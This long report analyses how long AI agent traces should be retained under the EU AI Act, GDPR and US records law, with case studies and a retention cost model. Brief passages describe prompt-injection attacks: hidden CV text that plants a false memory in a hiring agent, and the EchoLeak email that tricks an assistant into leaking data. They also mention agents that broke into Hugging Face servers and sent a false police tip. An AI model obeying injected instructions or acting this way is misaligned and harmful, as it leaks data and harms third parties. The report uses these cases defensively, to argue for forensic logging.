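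A system with a listed use can also avoid being classified as high-risk if its provider documents that it poses no significant risk, for example because it only converts CVs to a standard format. This exception does not cover systems that profile people. Conversely, an employer that adapts a general assistant such as OpenClaw to rank applicants may itself become the provider of a high-risk system.

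The AI Act sets no minimum retention period for agents outside its high-risk category, but the GDPR still limits how long a company may keep any personal data in their traces.

### What the GDPR allows a company to keep

The GDPR's principle of data minimisation limits a company to the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. Under storage limitation, the company may keep data that identifies people only for as long as that purpose requires, but the GDPR does not set a number of days. The right to erasure lets people ask a company to delete their data when, for example, it no longer needs the data or has no lawful basis for holding it.

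The right to erasure has exceptions that let a company keep data it needs to meet a legal obligation under EU or national law, or to establish, exercise or defend legal claims.

The AI Act leaves the GDPR intact, and the Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs applies unless data protection law provides otherwise. The better reading of this exception is that the minimum normally applies, because the GDPR already permits storage that another law requires. The GDPR would still govern what goes into the log and who can read it. The exception could also be read to let the GDPR's storage limitation principle shorten the six months, but nearly every hiring log contains personal data, so the minimum would then have little effect. No court has had to choose between these readings, because the duty to keep logs has not begun.

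To justify a retention window under both laws, a company has to connect each part of the trace to a purpose. From December 2027, an employer with a high-risk hiring agent can cite its legal obligation to keep logs for the first six months. To keep them for nine, it needs another basis, such as a legitimate interest in investigating mistakes, which it must weigh against the applicants' privacy. Its argument is much stronger if it can show that complaints usually arrive in the seventh or eighth month than if it only thinks the logs might be useful someday.

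The employer should record the retention period and the reasons for it before the agent starts work, and a data protection impact assessment is a natural place to do so. The GDPR requires this assessment for processing that is likely to pose a high risk to people, and Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers to use the provider's information about the system when they prepare it.

Until December 2027, an employer cannot cite the AI Act as the legal obligation that justifies keeping logs, although it may have other obligations under national law. For now, an employer worried about fines has more reason to delete traces than to keep them, because it can be fined under the GDPR for keeping too much but not yet under the AI Act for keeping too little.

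### A recruitment agent and a request for erasure

Suppose an employer uses a hiring agent in February 2028 to rank 400 applications for an accounting job. The agent reads each CV, searches the company's email for earlier contact with the applicant, scores the application and recommends 12 people for interview. A recruiter reviews the list and sends the rejections. The six-month rule applies because the vendor first sold the agent in January 2028 and the employer controls the agent's logs.

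The employer could divide the trace like this:

| Part of the trace | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Time of each step, model version, hiring criteria, tool calls and errors | Keep for at least six months |
| Each applicant's score, the recommendation and the recruiter's decision | Keep for at least six months, with a code in place of the name |
| The list that links codes to names | Keep separately for the same period, with access for very few people |
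| Reasoning text about the scores | Keep for the same period, with restricted access |
| CVs and cover letters | Store a reference to the original file instead of a second copy |
| Photos, home addresses and emails about other people | Leave out or redact |

The Act does not specify log fields for agents, so this division is an interpretation. The times, tool calls, scores and decisions are the events most clearly needed to monitor the agent and spot a risk. Replacing names with codes, which the GDPR calls pseudonymisation, reduces the harm from a leak, but the data is still personal data for the employer because the employer can look up the names.

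Restricting who can read the reasoning text protects applicants better than automatically redacting every mention of age, illness or family. If the agent marked an applicant down after noting a gap in her CV for cancer treatment, the sentence recording this is the evidence of discrimination, and redaction would remove it.

It is best to leave material out when the system writes the log. If the agent automatically logs whole CVs and the employer cuts them out a week later, a regulator might question whether the employer kept the log. A reference to the original CV is useful only while the original exists. Without the CV, investigators could see that the agent gave an applicant 3 out of 10 but not whether it had misread her qualifications.

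In April, the second month, a rejected applicant asks the employer to erase everything it has about her. The employer normally has one month to respond. It should delete extra copies of her application, any profile it saved for future vacancies, and any note about her in the agent's memory that the employer no longer needs. It should also pass the request on to vendors that hold her data on its behalf.

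The employer can keep her log entries until August because the AI Act still requires it to. It should explain this to her and tell her that she can complain to the data protection authority. In August it should delete the entries without waiting for a second request, unless it has another valid reason to keep them.

The applicant's original CV is a harder case, because the six-month rule covers logs but not the documents the agent read. The employer could rely on the exception for legal claims, since rejected applicants sometimes sue for discrimination. Countries set different deadlines for such suits, so how long an employer can justify keeping a CV also varies. A remote chance of a lawsuit would not justify keeping every CV for years.

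If her letter also accuses the employer of rejecting her because of a disability, the employer has a specific claim to prepare for and should keep her CV, the full trace of her assessment and enough of the other applicants' scores for a comparison until the dispute ends. It can still delete unrelated runs on schedule. She would be wise to ask for a copy before asking for erasure, because the trace may be her best evidence. Under the GDPR, she can also ask the employer to keep data she needs for a claim but stop using it for anything else.

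If she made the same request today, the employer could not cite the AI Act. It could still keep what it needed to defend itself against a likely claim, but it would have more trouble justifying keeping routine log entries, especially if she objected.

### Attacks that take longer than six months to notice

Six months of logs would have covered every event that OpenAI identified in the Hugging Face intrusion. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Predictable Paths* that six months may be too short for a slower attack, because an attacker can build up a compromise in small steps and the period may run out before anyone recognizes it. Their September paper draws on 23 experts from universities and industry to examine what companies should record when someone attacks an AI agent.

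The hiring agent could suffer such an attack. In January, an applicant hides text in a CV that gets the agent to save a false note in its memory that certificates from one training company count as a university degree. The agent gives a few more people high scores each month. A recruiter notices the pattern in September, but the employer deleted the January log in July. The surviving logs record the agent reading the note, but not which CV it came from.

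Pustozerova and colleagues also note that the Act prescribes no fields for tool calls, memory changes, or delegation between agents. They recommend recording all three, along with as much of the context the model received as possible, the source of any outside data, and the identity the agent used for each tool call. A company could keep a complete six-month log and still blame the wrong person, because delegation is easy to misread in transcripts like OpenClaw's.

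A third gap is that Article 73 requires a report only when an incident causes one of the listed harms. An employer that found the false note before it affected anyone would not have to report it, so other companies using the same agent might never hear of the weakness.

The paper makes a stronger case for better logs than for any particular longer retention period. It does not measure how long attacks on agents go unnoticed, and it acknowledges that few attacks have been documented outside research. It also leaves open how to reconcile such extensive logging with data minimisation. One compromise would be to keep a small security record for longer than the rest of the trace. A list of changes to the agent's memory, with the time and source of each, would have been enough to reconstruct the January attack without preserving 400 applications. The employer would still need a reason to keep any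 memory entry that describes a person.

The paper suggests a similar compromise for incident reports, which need not disclose everything in the log. A report could use broad categories instead of a narrative that might identify someone. The paper cites EU aviation rules, which combine mandatory reporting with the removal of identifying details and fair treatment of the people who report.

A regulator may not be able to fully explain an incident even with a good log. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes a hypothetical financial firm whose assistant gradually steers clients toward a fraudulent product. The firm can examine its prompts and tool calls, but only the model's provider can check whether corrupted training data caused the behavior. A regulator without help from either would see little more than inputs and outputs. The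 provider may also have updated the model since the incident, which is a good reason to include the model version in the log.

### General-purpose models and models used only in a laboratory

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of tasks. The strictest apply to models that pose "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. Article 55, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires their providers to "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office without undue delay. They must also secure the model and its infrastructure.

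These duties have applied since August 2025, although companies have until August 2027 to bring older models into compliance. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2026, according to the dates in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*.

A voluntary code of practice includes a commitment on incident reporting that Pustozerova and colleagues call the most operationally detailed EU text on the subject. They also note its acknowledgment that nobody can fully reconstruct an incident afterward. Companies that sign the code agree to keep the information they gather about a serious incident for at least five years. But neither the code nor Article 55 sets a minimum retention period for ordinary traces, so routine deletion can remove the trace before anyone notices the incident.

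These rules probably do not apply to a model that a company uses only inside its own laboratory. According to the text in Osborne Clarke (2026), the Act does not cover research, testing or development before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* applies this exclusion to the July intrusion. OpenAI had never placed the main model involved on the market, so Article 55 may not have required the company to report the intrusion.

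A regulator could still argue that the Act's model rules apply when a model breaks into another company's servers. One of the Act's recitals, which explain the law but are not binding, suggests that the rules should not apply to purely internal uses that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that does this arguably no longer fits that description. But the exemption for research and testing is in the binding text, and a court would probably give it more weight.

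Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants a law requiring companies to publish agent traces that show what engineers asked for and what the agents did. Publishing whole traces would conflict with the GDPR whenever they contained personal data that a company had no lawful basis to disclose. Requiring companies to keep the traces of internal tests for six months and show them to the AI Office on request would be easier to reconcile with the GDPR. At present, EU law can require a laboratory to delete personal data from those traces, but the AI Act does not require laboratories to keep the traces.

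## Disappearing messages and AI records in the US government

In March 2025, senior Trump administration officials discussed upcoming air strikes on Yemen's Houthi forces in a group chat on Signal, the app that Noland's team had used. Someone had added the journalist Jeffrey Goldberg by mistake. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the group exactly when warplanes would launch and bombs would drop. Michigan Public (2025) reported that screenshots in The Atlantic showed the chat's messages were set to disappear after one week.

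Federal agencies, like Wall Street firms, must keep certain records even when no one is suing them. But a court can do little for the public once those records are gone. In 2026 the government narrowed its view of what it must keep, first for the White House and then for AI.

### What the court could order after the Signal chat

The watchdog group American Oversight sued the same month. In *American Oversight v. Hegseth* (2025), Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia explained what the Federal Records Act of 1950 requires. Agencies must make and preserve records that adequately document their decisions and essential transactions. An agency head who learns that someone has unlawfully deleted records, or is about to, must tell the Archivist of the United States, who heads the National Archives. If the agency head does nothing or is involved in the deletion,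 the archivist must ask the attorney general to act and inform Congress. The acting archivist at the time was Marco Rubio, who was also secretary of state and a member of the chat.

On March 27, Boasberg brokered an agreement that the officials would make their best efforts to save all Signal messages from March 11 to 15. The Treasury Department had found only part of the chat. That day, its staff took images of the messages still on Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's phone.

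Goldberg's screenshots supplied part of the missing record, much as a third party's copies had exposed JPMorgan's traders. But the government did not deny that officials had used Signal more widely, and other chats may not have included a journalist who could keep a copy. Boasberg pointed out that officials had started saving the chat with Goldberg only after the press exposed it.

In June 2025 he refused most of what American Oversight had asked for. All five agencies had written rules requiring staff to copy work messages from outside apps to an official system, generally within 20 days. He found these rules adequate because they covered every work message, whether about "the planning of an office holiday party or an airstrike". The rules also forbade officials to let work messages disappear. But a message set to delete after one week could be gone 13 days before the deadline for copying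 it, and an auditor who checked on day 20 would see no sign that it had existed.

Courts can review an agency's recordkeeping policy, but under an earlier appeals court ruling they cannot review an individual employee's violation of that policy. American Oversight argued that when agency heads ignore the written rules, their conduct becomes the real policy. Boasberg accepted that leaders' behavior could influence their staff, but he saw no evidence that it had done so here. He contrasted the chats with the practice at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) of deleting lower-level employees' email accounts 30 days after the employees left, which was a policy because it affected a large share of the agency's messages.

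Boasberg also concluded that he could do nothing about messages already deleted. American Oversight had insisted that deleted Signal messages can't be recovered, to show that the case was urgent, and he held the group to that position. The Act didn't help either, since it requires agency heads to try to recover only records that someone has "removed", such as a file an official took home, and not records that someone has erased.

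Boasberg held that in this kind of lawsuit he could not directly order officials to preserve the messages that still existed. He instead ordered the agency heads to tell Rubio about any chats at risk, and ordered Rubio to ask the attorney general to protect them, though the attorney general could decline.

An adverse inference like the one against Noland would not have helped American Oversight, which wanted to read the messages rather than use them as evidence.

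### Whether the White House must keep records at all

A different law, the Presidential Records Act, covers the president and his senior advisers. Congress passed it in 1978, after the Watergate scandal, and made a president's official records public property. On April 1, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, declared the act "invalid in its entirety", according to a complaint that the Freedom of the Press Foundation (2026) filed later that month. The office argued that Congress had exceeded its oversight power because the act served no valid legislative purpose.

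The White House Counsel then told staff in a memo that they had to preserve official texts on personal accounts and devices only in limited cases, according to *Judge rules Trump White House must comply with Presidential Records Act*, by the watchdog group CREW. CREW and the foundation brought one of the lawsuits over the opinion, and American Oversight and the American Historical Association brought another. In *A New Low?*, the legal scholar Shaub (2026) called the office's claim extraordinary and a threat to decades of practice.

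Judge John Bates ruled for both groups of plaintiffs on May 20, finding the act likely constitutional. In response to the argument about legislative purpose, he wrote that the government's position would keep Congress and future presidents "from reflecting on experience", Good Morning America (2026) reported. His order in *Freedom of the Press Foundation v. Trump* (2026) required White House staff, starting on May 26, to comply fully with the act and not to delete presidential records. The order covers chief of staff Susie Wiles and the National Security Council, among others, but not President Trump or Vice President Vance, according to CBS News.

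Bates could grant more relief than Boasberg had, partly because the plaintiffs in his case were challenging a policy the government had announced. They did not first have to discover a hidden timer or prove that particular messages were about to be deleted.

The government appealed. *Do Americans own the president's papers?* (Johnson, 2026) reported the government's position that papers created in the White House belong to Trump, and said the case could reach the Supreme Court. At the October 16 hearing, the appeals judges pressed the government's lawyer to name a limit on the president's authority over the papers, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim*. No decision appears to have been published by early December.

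The outcome will also affect AI records. Dille (2026) reported in *Trump’s AI chatbot conversations may have to be preserved as presidential records* that two senior House Democrats were pressing for records of the president's own AI use. If the government wins, the president could treat his chatbot conversations as his property.

### What the National Archives counts as an AI record

The rest of the executive branch still has to follow the Federal Records Act. On August 21, 2026, the National Archives sent agencies guidance on how the Act applies to AI, with a cover memo titled *Memorandum to Federal Agency Records Officers* (Fischer, 2026). The government had more than 3.4 million AI users that May, according to an official cited in FedScoop's *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*, so how the Act applies determines whether agencies keep or delete a very large number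 of prompts.

The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* starts from the Act's definition of a record, which is information that an agency made or received in connection with public business and preserved, or has reason to preserve, as evidence of the agency's activities or for its informational value. Whether AI material is a record therefore depends on how the agency uses it, and using an AI platform does not in itself create one. Material may become a record if, for example, officials later rely on it in a decision, circulate it or put it into an agency system.

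If an employee asks a chatbot preliminary questions for a white paper but neither uses nor shares the answers, the Archives thinks the exchange is probably not a record, even if the software saved it. Agencies have long treated unshared rough notes the same way, and Congress wrote the Act partly to prevent unnecessary records. But an agency might need to keep the prompts its staff used to search for documents in response to a public request, because it may later have to explain the search to a court.

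The Archives applies the same test to audit trails, which are logs of what users asked an AI system and what it returned. A log that an employee turns on only as a memory aid is probably a personal file. A log that the agency itself keeps doesn't become a record just because it is stored, but it would become one if the agency captured it and used it "to conduct an investigation", according to the Archives passage quoted in Government Executive's *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* (2026).

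This is a poor rule for incidents, because a log becomes a record only when someone investigates. An agency can delete a log before it notices a mistake without violating the rule.

Agencies may also destroy many materials that do count as records, under schedules that the Archives publishes for common types. "Transitory" records are needed only briefly, and an agency can destroy them once it no longer needs them. "Intermediary" records exist to create a later record, and under the guidance agencies may destroy them once that later record exists. For example, an agency can destroy a recording of a meeting once somebody has written the minutes.

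According to the National Archives' *Frequently Asked Questions about GRS 5.2, Transitory and Intermediary Records* (2023), a record counts as transitory or intermediary only if it is not needed to meet a legal obligation or to "initiate, sustain, evaluate, or provide evidence of decision-making".

The Department of Energy has replaced these flexible rules with a fixed period. Under its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) about GRS 5.2, Transitory and Intermediary Records* (2023), as updated in August 2026, staff must destroy transitory and intermediary electronic records when they are 180 days old. Staff may not delete them earlier, but the department also no longer authorizes anyone to keep them longer for business use.

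### The objection that agencies can avoid oversight

Ramzanali and Mullins (2026) argue in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances* that agencies "effectively insulate their decisionmaking from oversight" when they fail to create records of their AI interactions. The Archives does not appear to have replied publicly.

The Archives' guidance partly answers the question, since anything officials rely on in a decision is likely to be a record. It also requires agencies' policies on AI materials to let Congress scrutinize the agencies' work and to protect the rights of people affected by government actions. But the Archives leaves each agency with "principal responsibility" for deciding what is a record, as FedScoop reported. An official who does not want to explain a decision may therefore help decide whether the prompts behind it are kept.

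Records requests to state and local governments have shown what such prompts can reveal. Reason's *Are the Government's Conversations with AI Accessible Under Public Records Laws* (2026) excerpts an article by the media lawyer Steve Zansberg about reporters who used Washington State's public records law to obtain city workers' ChatGPT conversations. The reporters found alleged bid-rigging, and they found that half of a letter in which the mayor of Bellingham sought state funds for a Native American tribe had come word for word from ChatGPT. The letter would have been on file anyway, but only the chats showed that ChatGPT had written part of it.

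Zansberg argues that officials' prompts and outputs should generally count as records when they concern public business. No court had published a decision on this by September 2026. Federal agencies have resisted requests for such material so far. The Department of Housing and Urban Development refused to release the prompts behind some of its policies, citing an exemption for internal deliberations. A judge can decide whether such an exemption applies as long as the prompts still exist. If the agency has classed them as personal notes and deleted them, a requester can't obtain them by suing.

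North Carolina has a workable alternative to the Archives' approach. Prompts there are subject to retention requirements, and officials generally may not destroy public records unless a retention schedule allows it, according to the UNC School of Government's *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Public Records Act*.

The Archives is probably right about the employee with the white paper. Keeping every idle question from millions of users would tell the public little and expose a lot about the employees. But in all five common uses of AI that its guidance lists, a person prompts the software to answer a question or to draft, summarize, transcribe or revise something. None involves an agent that works through cases by itself. The Archives says it may issue more guidance as new uses emerge.

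### An agent that screens benefit claims

Suppose a federal agency uses an AI agent to screen claims for disability benefits. The agent reads each applicant's medical reports and work history, compares them with the eligibility rules and recommends a decision. An official approves it, the software writes the decision letter, and the system deletes the agent's working steps. Ten weeks later, a rejected applicant appeals and says the agency ignored a report from her second doctor.

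The working steps were probably a record, because the agency relied on them in a decision and they were in a system it controlled. A lawyer for the agency would have a stronger argument that they were not a record if the agent ran on an outside company's servers and the agency collected only the recommendation. The Archives says an agency has not necessarily "received" information that merely stays on a third party's platform. But its definition of a record also covers what contractors make on an agency's behalf, so an agency should not be able to avoid the Act just by renting the agent.

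The agency's better defense is that the steps were intermediary because they existed only to produce the letter. That may be true of some steps, such as converting a file or doing a routine calculation. It is much harder to accept for the step in which the agent weighed the two doctors' reports, because that step is evidence of how the agency reached its decision. The Archives' questions and answers also exclude from the intermediary category early versions that show decision-making "not captured in the final record". If the letter states only that the medical evidence was insufficient, it doesn't capture whether the agent read the second report.

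Even if every step were intermediary, the agency might still have to keep the steps after it sends the letter. The Archives' summary says that agencies may destroy such records once the later record exists. The schedule's full wording, which the Energy Department quotes, lets an agency destroy them then or when it no longer needs them for business, "whichever is later". An agency that expects appeals arguably still needs them. A manager who read only the summary could easily set up the agent to delete them too early.

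On appeal, the agency could still produce the medical reports, the letter and the official's approval. It would also have the agent's code if the agency wrote or paid for it, because the Archives counts such code as a record. But a reviewer could not tell whether the agent had missed the second report, misread it or given it little weight for a good reason. The Justice Department now asks companies about this kind of reconstruction.

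The deletion could hurt the agency as well as the applicant. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, warns that an agency that relies on an AI analysis without examining its inputs may violate the law that governs agency decisions. The blog's example is an agency choosing between regulatory standards, but an official who approves a denial could face the same challenge. The agency would naturally respond with a record of the agent's steps and a note of what the official checked.

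Under the Energy Department's fixed period, the steps would have outlasted this appeal by more than three months. If the applicant had discovered the error in the eighth month, they would already have been deleted. A benefits agency would do better to keep them until the time for appeals has passed and any appeal is over. This would reduce privacy only slightly, because the agency already has the applicant's medical reports in her file and the trace can refer to them without copying them.

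If the agency kept deleting the steps, a lawsuit against it might go further than the one over Signal. Boasberg saw the Yemen chats as the conduct of a few individuals, which courts cannot review. A setting that erases the reasoning behind every claim looks more like the CDC's deletion of former employees' email, and a court could treat it as the agency's policy. But the court could not restore the deleted steps behind claims the agency had already decided.

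## What the cases show about how long to keep agent traces

Judges and regulators have dealt with messages lost after a day, a month or three months. In most cases, they decided when the organization should have stopped deleting messages. None has said how long an organization should keep agent traces.

### What decided the penalties

| Case | Who set the deletion, and when | What started the duty to keep | Did intent matter? | Result |
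|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Play Store | Google, years before the lawsuit | Foreseeable litigation, by August 2020 | Yes, the judge found it | Legal fees, and the jury could hold the lost chats against Google |
| Google, search and advertising | Google, with the same setting | Foreseeable litigation, from 2019 in the search case according to the Justice Department | Neither judge ruled on it | Criticism, but no sanction |
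| Noland | His team, the day after he learned of a subpoena | The FTC's request in May 2019 | Yes, the judge inferred it from the timing | Adverse inference |
| AllRide | A co-founder, four months before the lawsuit | The lawsuit, then an injunction | Yes, the judge inferred it from a pattern of destruction | Lost the right to contest the claims |
| Uber | Employees, at an unknown date | Plans to buy Otto in January 2016 | Undecided when the case settled | Waymo could tell the jury about the app |
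| Lockridge | A phone setting that he left on | A letter threatening to sue | Yes, the judge found only negligence | Legal fees, and both sides could tell the jury about the lost texts |
| Wall Street firms | Nobody, since employees texted on their own phones | A standing rule | No | More than $2 billion in penalties |
| OpenAI, copyright | OpenAI, as its normal policy | A court order in May 2025 | Not for the order | Had to stop deleting for over four months; a motion for sanctions is pending |
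| Yemen group chat | Someone in the chat, in March 2025 | A standing law | No | The court could not order anyone to recover deleted messages |

The length of the deletion period explains very little about the outcomes of these cases. AllRide kept email for 90 days and received the harshest sanction, while Google kept chats for one day and received only criticism in two of three cases. Each party's conduct once a dispute was foreseeable mattered far more. A company therefore can't find a safe retention period for its traces by copying one from these cases.

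Storing nothing may be safer in court than storing records for a while and then losing them. The Sedona Conference's *Commentary on Ephemeral Messaging* (2021), from a US legal research institute, describes several rulings on workplace chat systems. Federal courts in Kansas and Nebraska found that two health companies did not breach any duty by setting up instant messaging that saved nothing. However, a federal court in Illinois sanctioned a health center that had set its system to keep messages for up to two years and then failed to preserve the relevant ones.

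An older ruling in the same collection, *Phillip M. Adams v. Dell* (2009), gives deployers a reason not to switch off their agents' traces, as they might otherwise conclude they should. The court wrote that a company may design its records to suit its business purposes, but one of those purposes "must be accountability to third parties". That principle would suit agents well, but the 2015 version of Rule 37(e) gives judges no power to enforce it against a company that deleted its records before a dispute was foreseeable.

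A fixed legal minimum for keeping records can also affect a later lawsuit. *Rule 37(e)*, an article in the legal journal Judicature, argues that when a company knows about a separate duty to keep records and usually honors it, a lapse may suggest that it lost the evidence on purpose. For example, if a broker archived every agent email except those about one angry client, a court might suspect that the omission was deliberate.

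### How far traces resemble chats

Most of these rulings concern conversations between people, often about decisions that left other evidence, such as contracts and payments. An agent trace also records the agent's actions, and it is the only record of some of them.

People can also testify about a deleted chat. Lawyers questioned Noland and Google's executives under oath, and although the answers were often unhelpful, a judge could compare them with other evidence and decide whom to believe. An agent's later account is much less reliable. If someone asks it a month later why it sent an email, it will produce a plausible answer from whatever records it can still read. Reasoning text written during a run is already imperfect evidence, and an explanation written afterward deserves even less trust.

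Investigators also can't count on running the agent again. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, a proper rerun needs the complete inputs, the same model version, the same runtime environment and settings such as the random seed. Much of that information is in the trace, so a company that has lost the trace often can't set up the rerun. Even if the company has all of the information, the agent may behave differently, as Gruber and Hilgert found.

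In its commentary, the Sedona Conference suggests that courts could treat a disappearing message like a phone call, which a company has no general duty to record. This is reasonable for two colleagues arranging a meeting, because both can remember the call, but it works badly for an agent, because there may be no person who remembers what it did. The Conference also notes that a company that records its calls for business must preserve the recordings once a duty to do so begins. Software such as OpenClaw writes a transcript as it works, so its users are more like the company that records its calls.

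Traces are also more sensitive than most workplace chats, because an agent may copy whole files into them. The chat cases therefore understate both what a company loses by deleting traces and what other people risk when it keeps them.

### The case for deleting traces early

The Sedona Conference's commentary on messages makes the best general case for short retention, and most of its arguments also apply to traces. Automatic deletion reduces the risks to privacy and security, and it leaves a company less to search when someone asks to see or erase their data. A stolen trace can also do more damage than most stolen messages, because it may contain a password or access key that still works.

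The commentary defines ephemeral messaging as automatic deletion combined with end-to-end encryption, which prevents even the app's provider from reading a message. Ordinary agent traces lack this encryption. The model's provider has to process the text, and a monitoring vendor usually stores it in a form that engineers can search. People whose data is in a trace therefore depend more on deletion than people who use ephemeral messaging do.

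Storing old records costs money, but sorting them can be the harder problem. According to the commentary, companies struggle to delete old data because nobody remembers why they kept it or what it is worth. In 2019 Berlin's data protection commissioner fined the property company Deutsche Wohnen €14.5 million. The company had kept years-old private data in what regulators called "data graveyards". A company that saves every agent trace until someone has time to review it could end up in the same position.

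Candor is a weaker reason to delete agent traces than to delete employee chats. An employee may speak more openly in a chat that will disappear, but storage alone gives a model no reason to hold back. Storage can still affect how people use agents, though. If the company's approved agent keeps every prompt for a year, a manager who wants help thinking through a complaint against a colleague may use a personal account instead.

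The commentary also recommends disappearing messages for teams that respond to cyberattacks, since an intruder may be reading the company's email. This is sound during an attack, but deleting the messages can destroy the record of human decisions that investigators later need. At OpenAI, the June 27 advice that the test run did not have to stop turned out to be one of the most important facts in the Hugging Face case. A response team could keep that record by using disappearing messages for discussion and writing each decision in a permanent log.

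### The case for keeping them longer

People harmed by an agent often don't know that an agent was involved, as with the false tip to the Philadelphia police. If the company that ran the agent has deleted the trace, the person harmed may never get an explanation, let alone compensation.

Companies also learn from mistakes that hurt nobody. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that mature high-risk industries systematically collect near misses, while AI has no widely adopted equivalent. A near miss has no victim to complain about it, so someone has to find it in the traces, perhaps only after a later incident shows what to look for.

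Automatic monitoring also misses many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitoring software, reported 38.3% of production incidents. The study covered service failures, so the share could be quite different for harmful agent behavior. Still, the finding is a good reason not to set a retention period on the assumption that software will detect incidents within hours.

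Deployers have their own reason to keep traces, which can show that they did nothing wrong. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* discusses EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that led the assistant to reveal confidential data, without the user doing anything. Suppose such an email caused an accountant's AI assistant to send out a client's tax return, and the client accused the accountant of leaking it. A record of the email and the assistant's next steps could clear the accountant, but a log showing only that the file was sent from their account would make them look guilty.

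This last argument is the most likely to persuade a company because it doesn't depend on concern for outsiders. But a company can't know in advance whether a trace will help or hurt its case, so a lawyer who expects more traces to incriminate the company than to clear it will still recommend early deletion.

### A simple model of the retention window

The model below is an illustration, and the incident numbers and dollar amounts in it are invented. Let *r* be the retention window in days and *D* the detection delay, which varies from one incident to the next. Suppose that the trace is complete and that no other copy exists. Investigators can then reconstruct an incident only if *D* is no longer than *r*, so the share of incidents they can reconstruct is

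P(*D* ≤ *r*).

Extending the window by a day helps only with incidents whose delay falls between *r* and *r* + 1 days. If a company has *N* incidents a year and reconstructing one is worth *V*, the extra day is worth keeping while

*N* × *V* × P(*r* < *D* ≤ *r* + 1) > *C*.

Here *C* is the yearly cost of holding one more day's worth of traces, including storage and the expected harm to the people whose data the traces contain.

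Suppose a company has 20 incidents a year. It notices 80% of them within 15 days, 90% within 30, 97% within 90 and 99% within 180, and each reconstruction is worth $50,000.

| Change in the window | Extra incidents reconstructed each year | Average yearly gain for each added day |
|---|---|---|
| From 15 to 30 days | 2 | About $6,700 |
| From 30 to 90 days | 1.4 | About $1,200 |
| From 90 to 180 days | 0.4 | About $220 |

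If each added day costs $500 a year, the company should keep traces for about 90 days but not for 180. If its agents handle much larger sums and a reconstruction is worth $500,000, each day added between 90 and 180 is worth about $2,200 a year, so keeping traces for 180 days is worth the cost. A single default for every agent will therefore be too long for some and too short for others.

Deciding whose gains and losses to count is harder. A leak mostly harms the people in the traces. A trace that proves the company was at fault helps the victim but hurts the company, so the company might set *V* at zero or below for the incidents that outsiders most need explained. A minimum retention period set by law or contract therefore makes more sense than leaving the choice entirely to the company.

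Sidhu and colleagues recommend that organizations set targets for the mean time to detection. These targets help improve monitoring, but an average is a poor guide to how long to keep traces. If nine incidents are discovered after one day and a tenth after 91 days, the mean delay is ten days. Keeping traces for 15 days would exceed that mean, but the traces of the tenth incident would be deleted before it was discovered. That incident went unnoticed longest and may have done the most damage.

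#### Delays in the known cases

Few published agent incidents have dates precise enough to use in the model. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion on July 20, nine days after one of them first got a Hugging Face server to disclose credentials. OpenAI's technical report dates an early note in what became the agents' message board to May 12, 69 days before OpenAI made the link. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the false tip after 81 days, although it may have discovered the tip somewhat sooner.

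A 15-day or 30-day window covers only the nine-day delay, while a 90-day window covers all three. Three delays from two AI developers are far too few to estimate a distribution, and an ordinary company with no security team might take longer. Still, they suggest that moving a default from 15 to 30 days could achieve less than the invented figures imply, and that the gain from moving it from 30 to 90 could be larger.

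The known cases are also biased toward short delays between an incident and its discovery. Suppose 100 incidents occur, and staff would notice 60 of them within 30 days but could find the other 40 only by searching older traces. A company that deletes traces after 30 days finds only the 60 and concludes that 30 days has always been long enough, because it no longer has the traces that would show otherwise. Anthropic could find incidents that had raised no alarm because it still had hundreds of millions of old transcripts to search.

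Complaints from outsiders reduce this bias only if the company counts them, so it should record every complaint that arrives after the trace has expired, even if it can no longer check whether its agent was responsible. Microsoft's *Record Retention Policy for AI Governance Artifacts*, a template for companies that run agents, recommends noting what was deleted, when and by whom, and keeping each note for a year. These notes would help a company count the complaints it could no longer investigate.

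A company could also keep a small random sample of traces for a year and search it for problems that nobody reported. This would help the company estimate how many incidents its normal retention period misses, though the sample would be nearly useless for reconstructing a particular incident.

### Designs between keeping everything and deleting early

A company can keep different parts of a trace for different lengths of time. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails* suggests keeping debugging logs for 7 to 14 days, operational logs for 30 to 90 days and compliance logs for one to seven years. Microsoft suggests 90 days for traces and three years for audit logs. A company might therefore keep the list of an agent's actions for a year but the documents the agent read for only a month.

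Keeping records of actions longer than content is probably the best starting point, but the two are hard to separate. When an agent sends an email, the text of the email is part of the tool call. The cause of an incident is also often in the content. In the EchoLeak example, investigators could tell from a year-old list of actions that the assistant sent a file, but the email that tricked it would have been deleted long before. Keeping a fingerprint of each document (a short code computed from its contents) would at least let them confirm whether a copy found elsewhere was the one the agent read.

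Another option is to remove personal details before the software writes the log. AWS calls this the only reliable time to do so, because otherwise everyone who later opens the log would see the data. But the software has to decide what to remove before anyone knows what an investigation will need. If an agent pays the wrong Maria Garcia, a log that replaces both women's names with the same blank can't show the mix-up. Using a consistent code for each person would avoid that problem. Redaction also doesn't fully protect personal data. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from supposedly anonymized data.

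#### Freezing deletion after an alert

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends that developers store complete logs for a default period and extend that period if an investigation requires it. A company could automate the extension, so that any serious alert stops deletion of the related traces. This would let the company keep the default period short and still save the records most likely to matter.

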